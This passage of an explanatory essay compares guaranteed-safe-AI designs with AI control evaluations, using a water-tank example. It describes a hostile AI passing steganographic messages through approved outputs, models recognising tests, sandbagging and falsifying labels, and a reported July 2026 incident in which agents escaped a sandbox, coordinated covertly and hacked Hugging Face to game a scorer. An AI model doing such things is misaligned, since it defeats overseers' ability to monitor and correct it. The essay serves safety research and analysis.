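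Now suppose that the world model also allows cloudbursts of more than 2 cm, with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 in any minute. The verifier can no longer prove that the tank won't overfill, but it can prove that the probability of overfilling in any minute is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound is sound, which means that within the world model the true probability can't be higher. It may be lower, because a cloudburst won't overfill a half-empty tank.

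For a more complicated tank, the verifier might not be able to work out any such limit. It could instead simulate many minutes of random weather and count how often the tank overfills. This estimate converges on the right answer as the number of simulations grows. But if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 simulations contain no overflow, which would make the estimate zero. Unlike a sound bound, an estimate that is still converging can be too low when somebody has to rely on it.

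### The gatekeeper

For the tank, the AI proposes a setting for the next minute, and the gatekeeper does the sum before the command takes effect. At 94 cm, it allows u = 4, since 94 + 4 + 2 = 100. It refuses u = 5, because the level could then reach 101 cm.

Checking a real proposal would rarely be as simple as adding three numbers, so the usual plan is for the AI to supply a proof with its proposal, which the gatekeeper then only has to check. If the AI can't find a proof, the gatekeeper rejects the proposal, even if it happens to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish this approach, which verifies each output, from older proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI, which restrict the channels it can communicate through. But the AI must still have no way around the gatekeeper. Checking a sum about water levels gives no protection if the AI can also email the person who maintains the pump.

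The figure of 2 cm for rain is deliberately pessimistic. A sound overapproximation includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If it never actually rains more than 1.5 cm a minute, the world model is inexact, but whatever is safe in the model is still safe in reality. But the gatekeeper also rejects some harmless proposals. At 94 cm it would reject u = 4.5, although the level could never pass 100. The world model therefore only has to be right about the worst case and doesn't have to predict the weather.

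If rain adds 3 cm in a minute, the command that the gatekeeper approved at 94 cm fills the tank to 101 cm. The proof was valid, so rechecking it would reveal no mistake, but it assumed that rain adds no more than 2 cm in a minute.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include such doubts in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose it rains more than 2 cm in at most one minute in a thousand. The guaranteed probability is then 99.9% for a single minute, but only about 24% for a whole day of 1,440 minutes. The true probability for the day is probably much higher, because heavy rain often falls when the tank has room, but the guarantee no longer supports much confidence. With an error rate of one in a million, the guaranteed probability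 for the day is above 99.8%.

This is one reason to approve outputs for short periods. Short periods also let the AI do more. At 60 cm, the gatekeeper can allow up to 38 cm of pumping in the next minute. If it had to approve one setting for ten minutes with no further check, it would have to leave room for 20 cm of rain, and the pump could add only 2 cm a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system run for a fixed time, then switching it to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again.

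### The backup controller

A gatekeeper that refuses a command has to do something else. Switching everything off may be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. In a footnote to the ARIA document, Dalrymple describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs the advanced AI with a simple backup controller. The backup only has to be verifiably able to bring the system to a safe, stable state.

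Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could very likely still rescue the system afterward. If this check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. It can very likely still rescue the system at that point because the check before the previous action passed. The advanced controller therefore only has to keep the system recoverable from one step to the next, and never needs a proof that its long-term plan is safe.

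The tank's backup stops the pump and drains 4 cm a minute. Rain adds at most 2 cm a minute, so the level then falls by at least 2 cm a minute. Suppose the level is at most 100 cm at the start of some minute. If the gatekeeper approves the AI's command, the level is still at most 100 cm at the end of that minute. If it refuses, the backup runs, and the level ends at 98 cm or less. Either way, the next minute begins within the limit, so by induction the tank never overfills, no matter what the AI proposes or how long it runs.

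In this tank, every permitted level is also recoverable. That would change if the drain took a minute to open. At 99 cm the tank would still be within its limit, but rain could raise the level to 101 cm before any water drained. To allow for this delay, the gatekeeper would have to keep the level at 98 cm or below after each command, so at 94 cm it could allow no more than u = 2.

The backup depends on the world model too. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check a running system for signs that its world model is wrong. After the 3 cm of rain that took the level to 101, a monitor could detect that the water had risen by 7 cm in a minute when the world model allowed 6. The backup would then take over and bring the level back to 100 within the next minute, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. If rain added 5 cm a minute, the tank would keep filling even with the drain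 open.

### What a hostile model could still say

An output can be safe according to the specification and still carry a message. At 94 cm, the gatekeeper would approve any whole-number setting from 0 to 4. A hostile AI could use the five settings as a code to pass just over two bits a minute to another AI watching the pump. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography, and most specifications wouldn't rule it out.

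One remedy is to also require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. Suppose the specification also requires the pump to add as many whole centimetres as it safely can. At 94 cm the only correct answer is 4. The code relied on a choice between correct answers, which the AI no longer has. It can only give that answer or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit.

Uniqueness is a demanding requirement. Many Rust programs do the same thing as a given C program, so a specification that allowed only one would have to dictate even the order of the lines. A weaker rule would limit how much choice the AI has, but even one bit per question adds up over many questions, especially if the AI can also choose when to answer. Proofs raise the same problem. There are usually many ways to prove something, so a person who reads a hostile AI's proof is reading text that the AI chose.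 Letting only the checker see the proof would be safer, which counts against the human-readable proofs at the top of the verifier scale.

Even when the answer is unique, the AI can still refuse to give it, including at the worst possible moment. A safety specification doesn't rule this out unless it defines refusal as unsafe.

### Machines that refuse unproven code

The gatekeeper for the tank protects one tank from one AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checks into machines everywhere. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software contains a formal proof that running it will meet certain specifications. They add provably compliant hardware, which checks the proof and won't run the software without it. Rules they call provable contracts would govern physical devices in the same way. For example, a drone couldn't take off until secure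 hardware had confirmed that the flight met its specification. Further contracts would determine how people may change the rules, such as by a vote.

They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software would produce only things that are provably safe for humans, the chips in the data centre would run only certified AI programs, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a safety proof, and the drones would not take off. The group would have to defeat the checks at every stage. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and AI would write most of the code and the proofs.

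Unlike the other designs, this one covers AI in the hands of people who don't want to be safe. But it depends on nearly all sufficiently powerful hardware being compliant. A factory that secretly made ordinary chips would let the group bypass several of the checks at once.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. This is true of mathematics, but a proof about a physical system only shows that something is impossible within a model of that system, as with the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs assumed that the chips did exactly what their designs specified. The proposal therefore extends verification down to the sensors, memory and processors, and includes hardware that would automatically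 erase secret keys if someone tampered with it.

### The original ARIA design

In Dalrymple's design for ARIA, the gatekeeper is a whole workflow for producing a safe AI system. Developers start with one of the most capable AI models and adapt copies of it to different jobs. Some copies help experts write the world model and the specification by extracting mathematical models from scientific papers, fitting them to data or asking the experts about risks and benefits. People review every change, as programmers do with shared code.

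The developers turn another copy into a controller for something like an electricity grid, and shape it during training so that proofs about its behaviour are easier to find. An AI system then searches for a proof of this claim:

for every starting condition in the world model, probability that the controller's course of action is unsafe ≤ p%

A formally verified checker examines the certificate. The certified claim covers an infinite family of conditions, whereas an ordinary evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions. Groups of affected people would also deliberate over what p should be and whether the benefits justify deployment.

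The tank's gatekeeper approves one command at a time, but the main version of this design certifies the entire controller before anyone uses it. That requires a proof about a neural network, so Dalrymple expects to prune the controller or distil it into a simpler form. The proof covers how the controller behaves in the modelled surroundings but doesn't explain what its parts are doing. The alternative design, which has a backup controller, avoids certifying the network in advance, but its verifier has to keep up with the system in real time.

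Dalrymple would allow the system that searches for proofs to be far more capable than people, but would limit the copies that write the world model to roughly human ability. This limit makes sense if the models are untrusted, because a hostile AI that helped to describe the tank could do harm without attacking the proof checker. If it wrote that rain adds at most 2 cm when the records show 3, every later proof would be valid but useless, and the only defence would be for the auditors to notice the error. The May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, no longer has agreement on a gatekeeper as its goal. In it, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proving gets easier.

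### Bengio's cautious committee

Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs and ARIA's certificates need people to settle on a world model first. Bengio (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looks for a guarantee that works while people are still unsure which description of the world is right. His guardrail would assign each of many theories a probability based on how well it fits the evidence, and would assess the risk of each action just before an AI took it.

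Suppose three theories of the local weather remain. The first has a probability of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance that a certain command will overfill the tank. The second has a probability of 9% and gives a 1% chance, and the third has a probability of 1% and gives a 5% chance. The weighted average is 0.23%, but if the third theory is true, the real risk is more than 20 times as high. Bengio compares the theories to members of a committee. If one member is right, the highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk. A guardrail based on the highest prediction would use 5%.

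If the guardrail used every conceivable theory, at least one would predict disaster from any action, and the guardrail would block everything. Bengio therefore searches for theories that are cautious but still plausible given the evidence. His main results show when the risk predicted by such a theory gives a probabilistic limit on the true risk. Only some of them assume that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The limit depends on the true theory being among the candidates and remaining plausible as evidence comes in.

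The same method can handle uncertainty about the specification. If the instruction is to keep the tank from getting too full, and it is unclear whether that means the rim or a painted line below it, the guardrail can account for both readings rather than commit to one that may be wrong.

No computer can weigh all possible theories exactly. Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues expect large neural networks to approximate the probabilities and to get closer to the right answer with more training. In practice, the theorem's limit would then depend on an estimate that is still converging. This is weaker than the certificate in the ARIA design, but it requires less work from people, who would otherwise have to write and audit a single world model.

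*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents Scientist AI, Bengio's larger proposal, as a safer path than building superintelligent agents. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own, and one use would be as a guardrail for AI agents.

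## How far can adversarial tests be trusted?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for world models and proofs largely on the grounds that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. AI control also depends on tests, but its tests are designed so that a model gains nothing by behaving well.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that red teams are useful, because a developer who learns of dangerous behaviour can fix it or stop. They object to concluding that a system is safe when the red team finds nothing, because the team may have missed something. In the extreme case, someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and some backdoors are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. After release, outsiders will also attack the system, and some may be better at finding dangerous inputs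 than the red team was.

Trusting a test also means assuming that later inputs will resemble the ones the testers used. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect this assumption to fail, because widespread use of powerful AI will itself create new situations. A deceptive model could also look for features that occur only in tests and behave well whenever it finds them.

They do think some kinds of testing can support stronger claims. If two redundant components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million. This could help a car that detects objects with both a camera and a laser, or a developer that has several models screen for malicious requests. But a hostile model would look for an action that gets past every monitor, so multiplying the monitors' separate failure rates would be far too optimistic.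 Control evaluations avoid this mistake by testing attacks against all the safeguards together.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

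A series of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim that a system's failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such series. A claim of one in a million needs about 3 million trials without a failure, which is feasible for short automated tasks but impractical for tasks that take days or require human review.

By this rule, the driverless car in Dalrymple and colleagues' example would need to drive three million miles without a failure, not one million, for 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

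The bound applies only under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model, describes a test in which Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels. Astra never did so in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which puts the upper bound at 0.015%. In 10,000 baseline runs, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times the bound. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference when it gave Astra hard, simulated hacking exercises. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

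The bound also doesn't carry over to the next version of a model. In the 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo, a version of o4-mini given anti-scheming training never deliberately underperformed in 600 runs of one test, so the bound was 0.5%. After further training to make it more capable, it underperformed in 14 of 600 runs, or 2.3%. In many of those runs, it reasoned about how it would be graded.

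### When the model can recognise a test

If a model recognises every test and behaves well only in tests, even 3 million clean trials give no information about what it does in real use. If it recognises 90% of them, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even 1% may be too low, because it assumes that the model takes the other 300 trials for real use, and a cautious schemer might also behave well whenever it was unsure.

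Apollo found written signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Discarding the samples with such signs would be tolerable, though it would roughly halve the number of trials and double the bound. A worse problem is that Astra may have recognised an unknown number of other tests without writing anything about it. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

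Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex and had Astra redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, against 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real record from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

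Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the flagged behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, such plans should occur in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, so the bound covers only plans the monitor would have recognised.

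A result of zero can also come from fixing the particular behaviour that a test measures. In response to a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed a tempting but off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra specifically for this test, although its training does penalise cheating. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by the AI publication Transformer, wasn't encouraged by such sudden drops to near zero, which suggested to him that OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole" by covering up specific problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable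 across settings.

Awareness of tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes this, the results exaggerate the danger. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether that is the case. It notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking prohibited actions.

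### The control reply

Control researchers agree with most of this, so their evaluations measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to misbehave.

Once the red team has settled on an attack, the developer can run it thousands of times and use the 3/n rule to bound how often it succeeds. But the rule can't measure the chance that a better attack exists. People don't find attacks by drawing them at random, so no formula can turn three months of failed searching into a probability. How far the test can be trusted therefore depends heavily on Redwood Research's condition that the red team be at least as good as the model at finding attacks.

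Redwood gives several reasons to expect this of early models. The red team can have many people, AI assistance and as much time as it needs. It knows exactly what the safeguards are and can practise against them, while the model knows less and gets little practice. The model also can't plan at length if long plans require written reasoning and a monitor reads that reasoning. The evaluation gives the model an extra advantage, because the red team gives it a strategy that might run to 4,000 words.

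The developer also has to know what the model can do, even if the model is holding back. Redwood would mainly rely on training, which should bring out hidden abilities. The developer could also test the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty or extrapolate from smaller models. Redwood admits serious concerns about these methods, especially for abilities that depend on long reasoning nobody can read.

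Redwood made these arguments when models were much weaker. Events in 2026 have tested some of them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents running on these models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could get credit for tasks that were often impossible.

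Whether this counts against AI control depends on which safeguards were running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident give the following picture:

| Safeguard | During the July tests | What happened, or what OpenAI thinks would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment with network limits | In force, and tested beforehand | Agents got out through previously unknown flaws |
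| Security alerts on OpenAI's own systems | In force | They detected unusual activity several times, but the tests continued or restarted until 19 July |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking work | Off, to measure the models' full ability | They would have flagged the work as unsafe |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Not applied | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
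| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not applied | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI itself made the claims about the safeguards that weren't running, and did so with hindsight. The claim about monitoring refers to the system OpenAI had in August, after it had used the incident to improve its monitors. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their job didn't include checking OpenAI's report or its planned fixes.

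This was a test of dangerous abilities with most of the usual safeguards off. It wasn't a control evaluation that gave the wrong result, because nobody had tested a full set of safeguards against a red team playing the model. It also wasn't a failure of guaranteed safe AI, because nobody had claimed to have a proof.

The incident counts against some of the assumptions behind control evaluations, including the assumption that testers are at least as good as the models at finding failures. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents still found flaws that the testers had missed. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its defences regularly. That would help the testers keep up, but a developer that can't trust its models can't be sure that they report everything they find.

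An alert also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to trace suspicious activity to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after the agents' activity brought down an internal service, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. A control evaluation that counted every alert as a success would have made these safeguards look much better than they were.

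Redwood had also expected models to get little practice and to find it hard to coordinate. But the July agents kept going for days and shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability couldn't have reached some of the same milestones alone. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Failures like these aren't independent, so testing one agent at a time thousands of times without a failure might have revealed nothing about what the agents would do together.

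The agents' lack of information did hold them back, as Redwood would expect. Many already had the right answers to their tasks but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them, so they kept attacking for no benefit. They were also easier to catch than a schemer would be, because they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and, in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

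Redwood had also responded to the objection that control evaluations are dangerous, arguing that developers can make them much safer than ordinary use. In July, OpenAI's tests had fewer safeguards than its products. Redwood may still be right that this is possible, but developers can't assume that a test is safer than ordinary use.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The red team's advantage depends partly on a monitor reading the model's written reasoning, and such monitoring has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got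 through sabotage tasks as well. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. It also found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

But Transformer reports AISI's finding that Astra could, without written reasoning, solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Solving a maths problem isn't the same as planning an attack, and half an hour is much shorter than the days the July agents spent. Still, it is long enough that a red team can no longer assume a monitored model has no time to plan.

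Undetected underperformance is a particular problem for control, because a control evaluation begins by measuring what the model can do. According to Transformer, OpenAI concedes in the system card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". This doesn't show that control evaluations fail, because OpenAI was testing whether monitors would notice underperformance, whereas Redwood would train the model to do its best, which might remove the underperformance. But a developer now needs to show that this training works, because it can't rely on monitors to catch any underperformance that remains.

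OpenAI still considers Astra the better aligned model because Astra broke rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Such behavioural evidence is weaker when the model often recognises tests. This problem affects guaranteed safe AI less, at least where a proof is available, because checking a proof doesn't require reading the model's reasoning.

### How much Redwood discounts its own results

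If a control evaluation estimated a less than 1% chance of catastrophe given that the models are scheming, Redwood thinks the actual risk would probably be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might be wrong.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Taken at face value, a measured risk of 1% would mean an overall risk of 0.2%. With Redwood's discount, the overall risk would be between 1% and 4%.

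Running the same evaluation more times would hardly change this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the red team has missed a much better attack, in which case scheming would lead to catastrophe half the time. If the measured risk is 1%, the true risk given scheming is about 5.9%. If the developer reduces the measured risk to 0.01%, the true risk is still about 5%. Only better red teams, or better ways of finding out what a model can do, would bring it down much further.

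Redwood's range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it predates both the July incident and Astra. The agents found flaws that testers had missed, and monitoring has become less reliable, so the upper end now seems the safer assumption. If the true risk given scheming is 20%, a developer that wants to keep the overall risk to 1% must also show that the chance of scheming is at most 5%. Control evaluations can't show that, because they assume that the model is scheming. The developer would need other evidence about the model's aims, but much of what it has comes from watching the model in tests.

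## Can the model of the world be good enough?

The central objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof is only as good as the world model and specification it starts from. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point, since they define the guarantee relative to the world model. They disagree with their critics about whether anyone can write good enough world models for the tasks people would want an untrusted AI to do.

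Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complains that the framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". He maintains Hypothesis, a program-testing library that he says about a million developers use, and he wants verification to be part of a portfolio. But he sees gaps between the properties people care about and the specification meant to ensure them, between the specification and the program that carries it out, and between the program and what happens in reality. A proof can close the second gap, but the developer still has to convince everybody that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

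Andrew Dickson made a similar case in 2024, starting from how engineers use formal verification today. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of bugs in its code. It didn't guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites puts software at about 20% of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

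Dickson also argues that proofs about physical outcomes would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, we could easily think of several examples. No driverless car comes with a proof that it won't crash, though developers have spent heavily on safety. This argument is weaker than it seems, because proofs may be missing only because they have taken so much work to write, and AI is making them easier to write. But a proof that a car won't crash would still need a description of the road and the people on it.

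Dickson also considers a buyer who receives a perfect proof about a machine. The buyer can check the proof, but can't easily check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing faults or hidden backdoors. That would take intrusive and repeated inspections. Dickson thinks the customer has no way to check an AI service that runs on somebody else's computers.

Moving a problem can still be progress. Nobody can read through a large neural network and find out why it proposed a certain pump setting, but an engineer can look up how hard it rains. So the strength of the objection depends on whether, for a given task, people can check the world model more easily than they can check the AI.

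### Three guarantees about DNA

The sharpest dispute has been over DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such machines to refuse to run without a safety proof. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said it asked for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro and Nora Ammann both defended the idea, but they were defending different guarantees, and neither was the one he had attacked:

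| What the proof would show | What the world model has to describe | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA won't harm anyone (the version critics attack) | The human body, and the ways people might use the DNA | Whether the definition of harm is right |
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list (Omohundro) | The machine, including attempts to tamper with it | Whether the sequences on the list are safe |
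| A virus with this DNA couldn't get into a human cell (Ammann) | How viruses interact with the surface of human cells | Harm that doesn't involve a virus entering a cell |

Dickson criticizes the idea of proving harmlessness. He argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modeled 20 minutes of activity in a deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Biologists would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

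Those figures are a good reason to give up on proving that a sequence is harmless, but they don't affect Omohundro's version. He replied to Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark weren't proposing an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe for humans. Someone else, such as a biosafety board, would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would be provably unable to make anything that wasn't on it. Checking a sequence against a list is simple, but it is hard to build a machine that a rogue AI or its human helpers can't physically subvert. That problem involves locks, chips and sensors, which engineers understand far better than they understand the body.

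This is much more believable, but it claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which describes design software that produces only things that are provably safe for humans. The critics were fair to read that claim literally. With a list, the board has to make all the biological judgments. If it approves something dangerous, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct. The list would also delay research on new sequences until the board had considered them. In a related exercise, Hatfield-Dodds once asked supporters of the approach to write a world model and specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on biosecurity.

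Ammann's version could in principle check a sequence nobody had seen before. She agrees with Dickson that predicting exactly how many times an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But she argues that to guarantee a virus won't infect anyone, a verifier only has to rule out the virus getting into human cells, and it can treat every doubtful case as dangerous. Some useful gene therapies would fail the check, which she accepts. She says all this is too hard at present and is counting on AI progress to make it possible.

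Her argument answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do. But although the model may wrongly flag any number of harmless sequences, it must never miss a dangerous one, and biologists would have to show that it wouldn't, even for proteins unlike any they have tested. Dickson also pointed out that DNA can do harm without being the genome of a virus. Omohundro's is the only one of the three guarantees that engineers could plausibly attempt with today's science.

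### Does the world model have to be as capable as the AI?

In May 2024, Joar Skalse argued about this question at length with a sceptic who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in the comments on the forum post announcing Skalse's paper with Dalrymple and other colleagues.

The sceptic used another commenter's example of an AI that writes code, some of which contains a zero-day, a security flaw that nobody else knows about. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from safe code, a cautious gatekeeper has to treat all code as dangerous, and the developer can never run any of it. If the world model can distinguish them, it is probably nearly as intelligent as the AI that wrote the code. The sceptic concluded that being conservative helps very little, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world well.

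Skalse replied that the world model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, and only for the kinds of output the AI may produce. The sceptic doubted that this would make the job easier. Whether somebody gets hurt may depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting that one variable could be as hard as predicting everything. The sceptic compared it to asking for a program that predicts the next word, but only in lower case and only for scientific papers, which would hardly be easier to build than one that handles all text.

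Skalse gave examples from existing practice to show that it can be easier. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given certain assumptions, without a model of the people who will use it. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within a fixed time without predicting what users will type. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. He thought developers might similarly prove that an AI will never copy itself to an outside computer, or never tamper with a particular sensor.

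The sceptic agreed that such checks are useful, but said that conventional tools can already do them. The question is whether a specially built world model could check interesting cases that those tools can't. A world model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be no use for this even if people could understand it completely. It would have to be smarter or have very different abilities. Skalse chose different abilities, because a safety proof usually needs deep knowledge of a narrow subject and GPT-3's knowledge is broad but shallow. He suggested a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, which people could use to check an AI that designs drugs. Nobody has such a model, and Dickson's figures suggest it may be far off, although Skalse thought AI tools might help to produce one before very long.

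His best example is chess. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that nobody can beat a chess-playing AI in n moves or fewer. A red team could play many games against it and still miss a winning line. The rules of chess are much simpler than good play, so the developer could instead train a second network to predict which moves are legal and how they change the board. The developer would estimate how often those predictions are wrong, then prove that no line of play within those rules beats the AI in n moves or fewer. The world model is far less capable than the AI, since it doesn't play chess at all.

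Even so, the two parts of this guarantee are mismatched, because the proof covers every possible line of play but the error estimate is an average. If the network gets one position in a million wrong, a game that passes through 100 positions has at most a 0.01% chance of meeting an error when nobody is seeking them out. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so the network would be wrong about more than 10³⁴ of them, and a player who knew where they were could steer towards one. Skalse admits that the AI might target such errors, and proposes switching it off as soon as the game departs from the network's predictions. This works in chess because one surprising move does no harm.

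The comparison with bridges has the same weakness, because an earthquake isn't an adversary searching for mistakes in an engineer's calculations. Omohundro makes this point about his own side's plans in a separate exchange. A mechanical engineer has a reliable model of how steel beams bend, but someone can make that model false by tampering with the manufacture of the beams. He concludes that formal models must also include the ways an adversary could break their assumptions, which makes the models considerably larger.

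The sceptic also asked how anyone would find out what a learned world model predicts about harm. A network trained to predict camera images might in some sense contain the information that a person is about to be hurt, but not in a form people can read. Skalse wasn't optimistic about extracting such information. He would rather train a network to predict the harm directly, or have people and language models write the world model by hand. The sceptic objected that people can label only some of the cases, and that the network may be wrong about the rest. Skalse's chess guarantee therefore applies only to situations that resemble the training data. This restriction is awkward for him because Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary testing for relying on the future to resemble the tests.

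Skalse seems right about tasks where somebody can write down what the output has to do. When an AI translates a program from C to Rust, a simple verifier is enough, because it only has to check the AI's proof. In the example, the sceptic confuses finding out whether code is safe with checking somebody else's proof that it is.

The sceptic seems right when there is no such statement to check against. If a company asks an AI to improve its website, no specification separates the features the company wants from the ones it would object to, and telling them apart takes something close to the AI's own understanding of people and business. The same is true of research advice.

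Agents that act on existing computer systems are a harder case. One participant in the discussions of the paper had assumed that a guarantee would have to show that a whole code base contained no zero-days, but accepted that it might be enough to show that the action under review was extremely unlikely to exploit one, which would be easier. But the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 used flaws that nobody knew about. To rule out such an action, the world model would have to include the possibility that any unverified program might do anything at all when it receives a message, and the gatekeeper would then have to stop the agent from sending messages to nearly all the software in use today. A guarantee would become practical only as developers replaced that software with verified programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro want them to.

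Even in cryptography, where Skalse's case is strongest, software developed with formal proofs has recently had vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five that the company published that February in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a maker of formally verified software. CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Symbolic Software disputes this, but it isn't neutral, since it also accuses CE Labs of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes. If CE Labs is right, the proofs held and the vulnerabilities lay in what they didn't cover.

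### When a cautious model rules out too much

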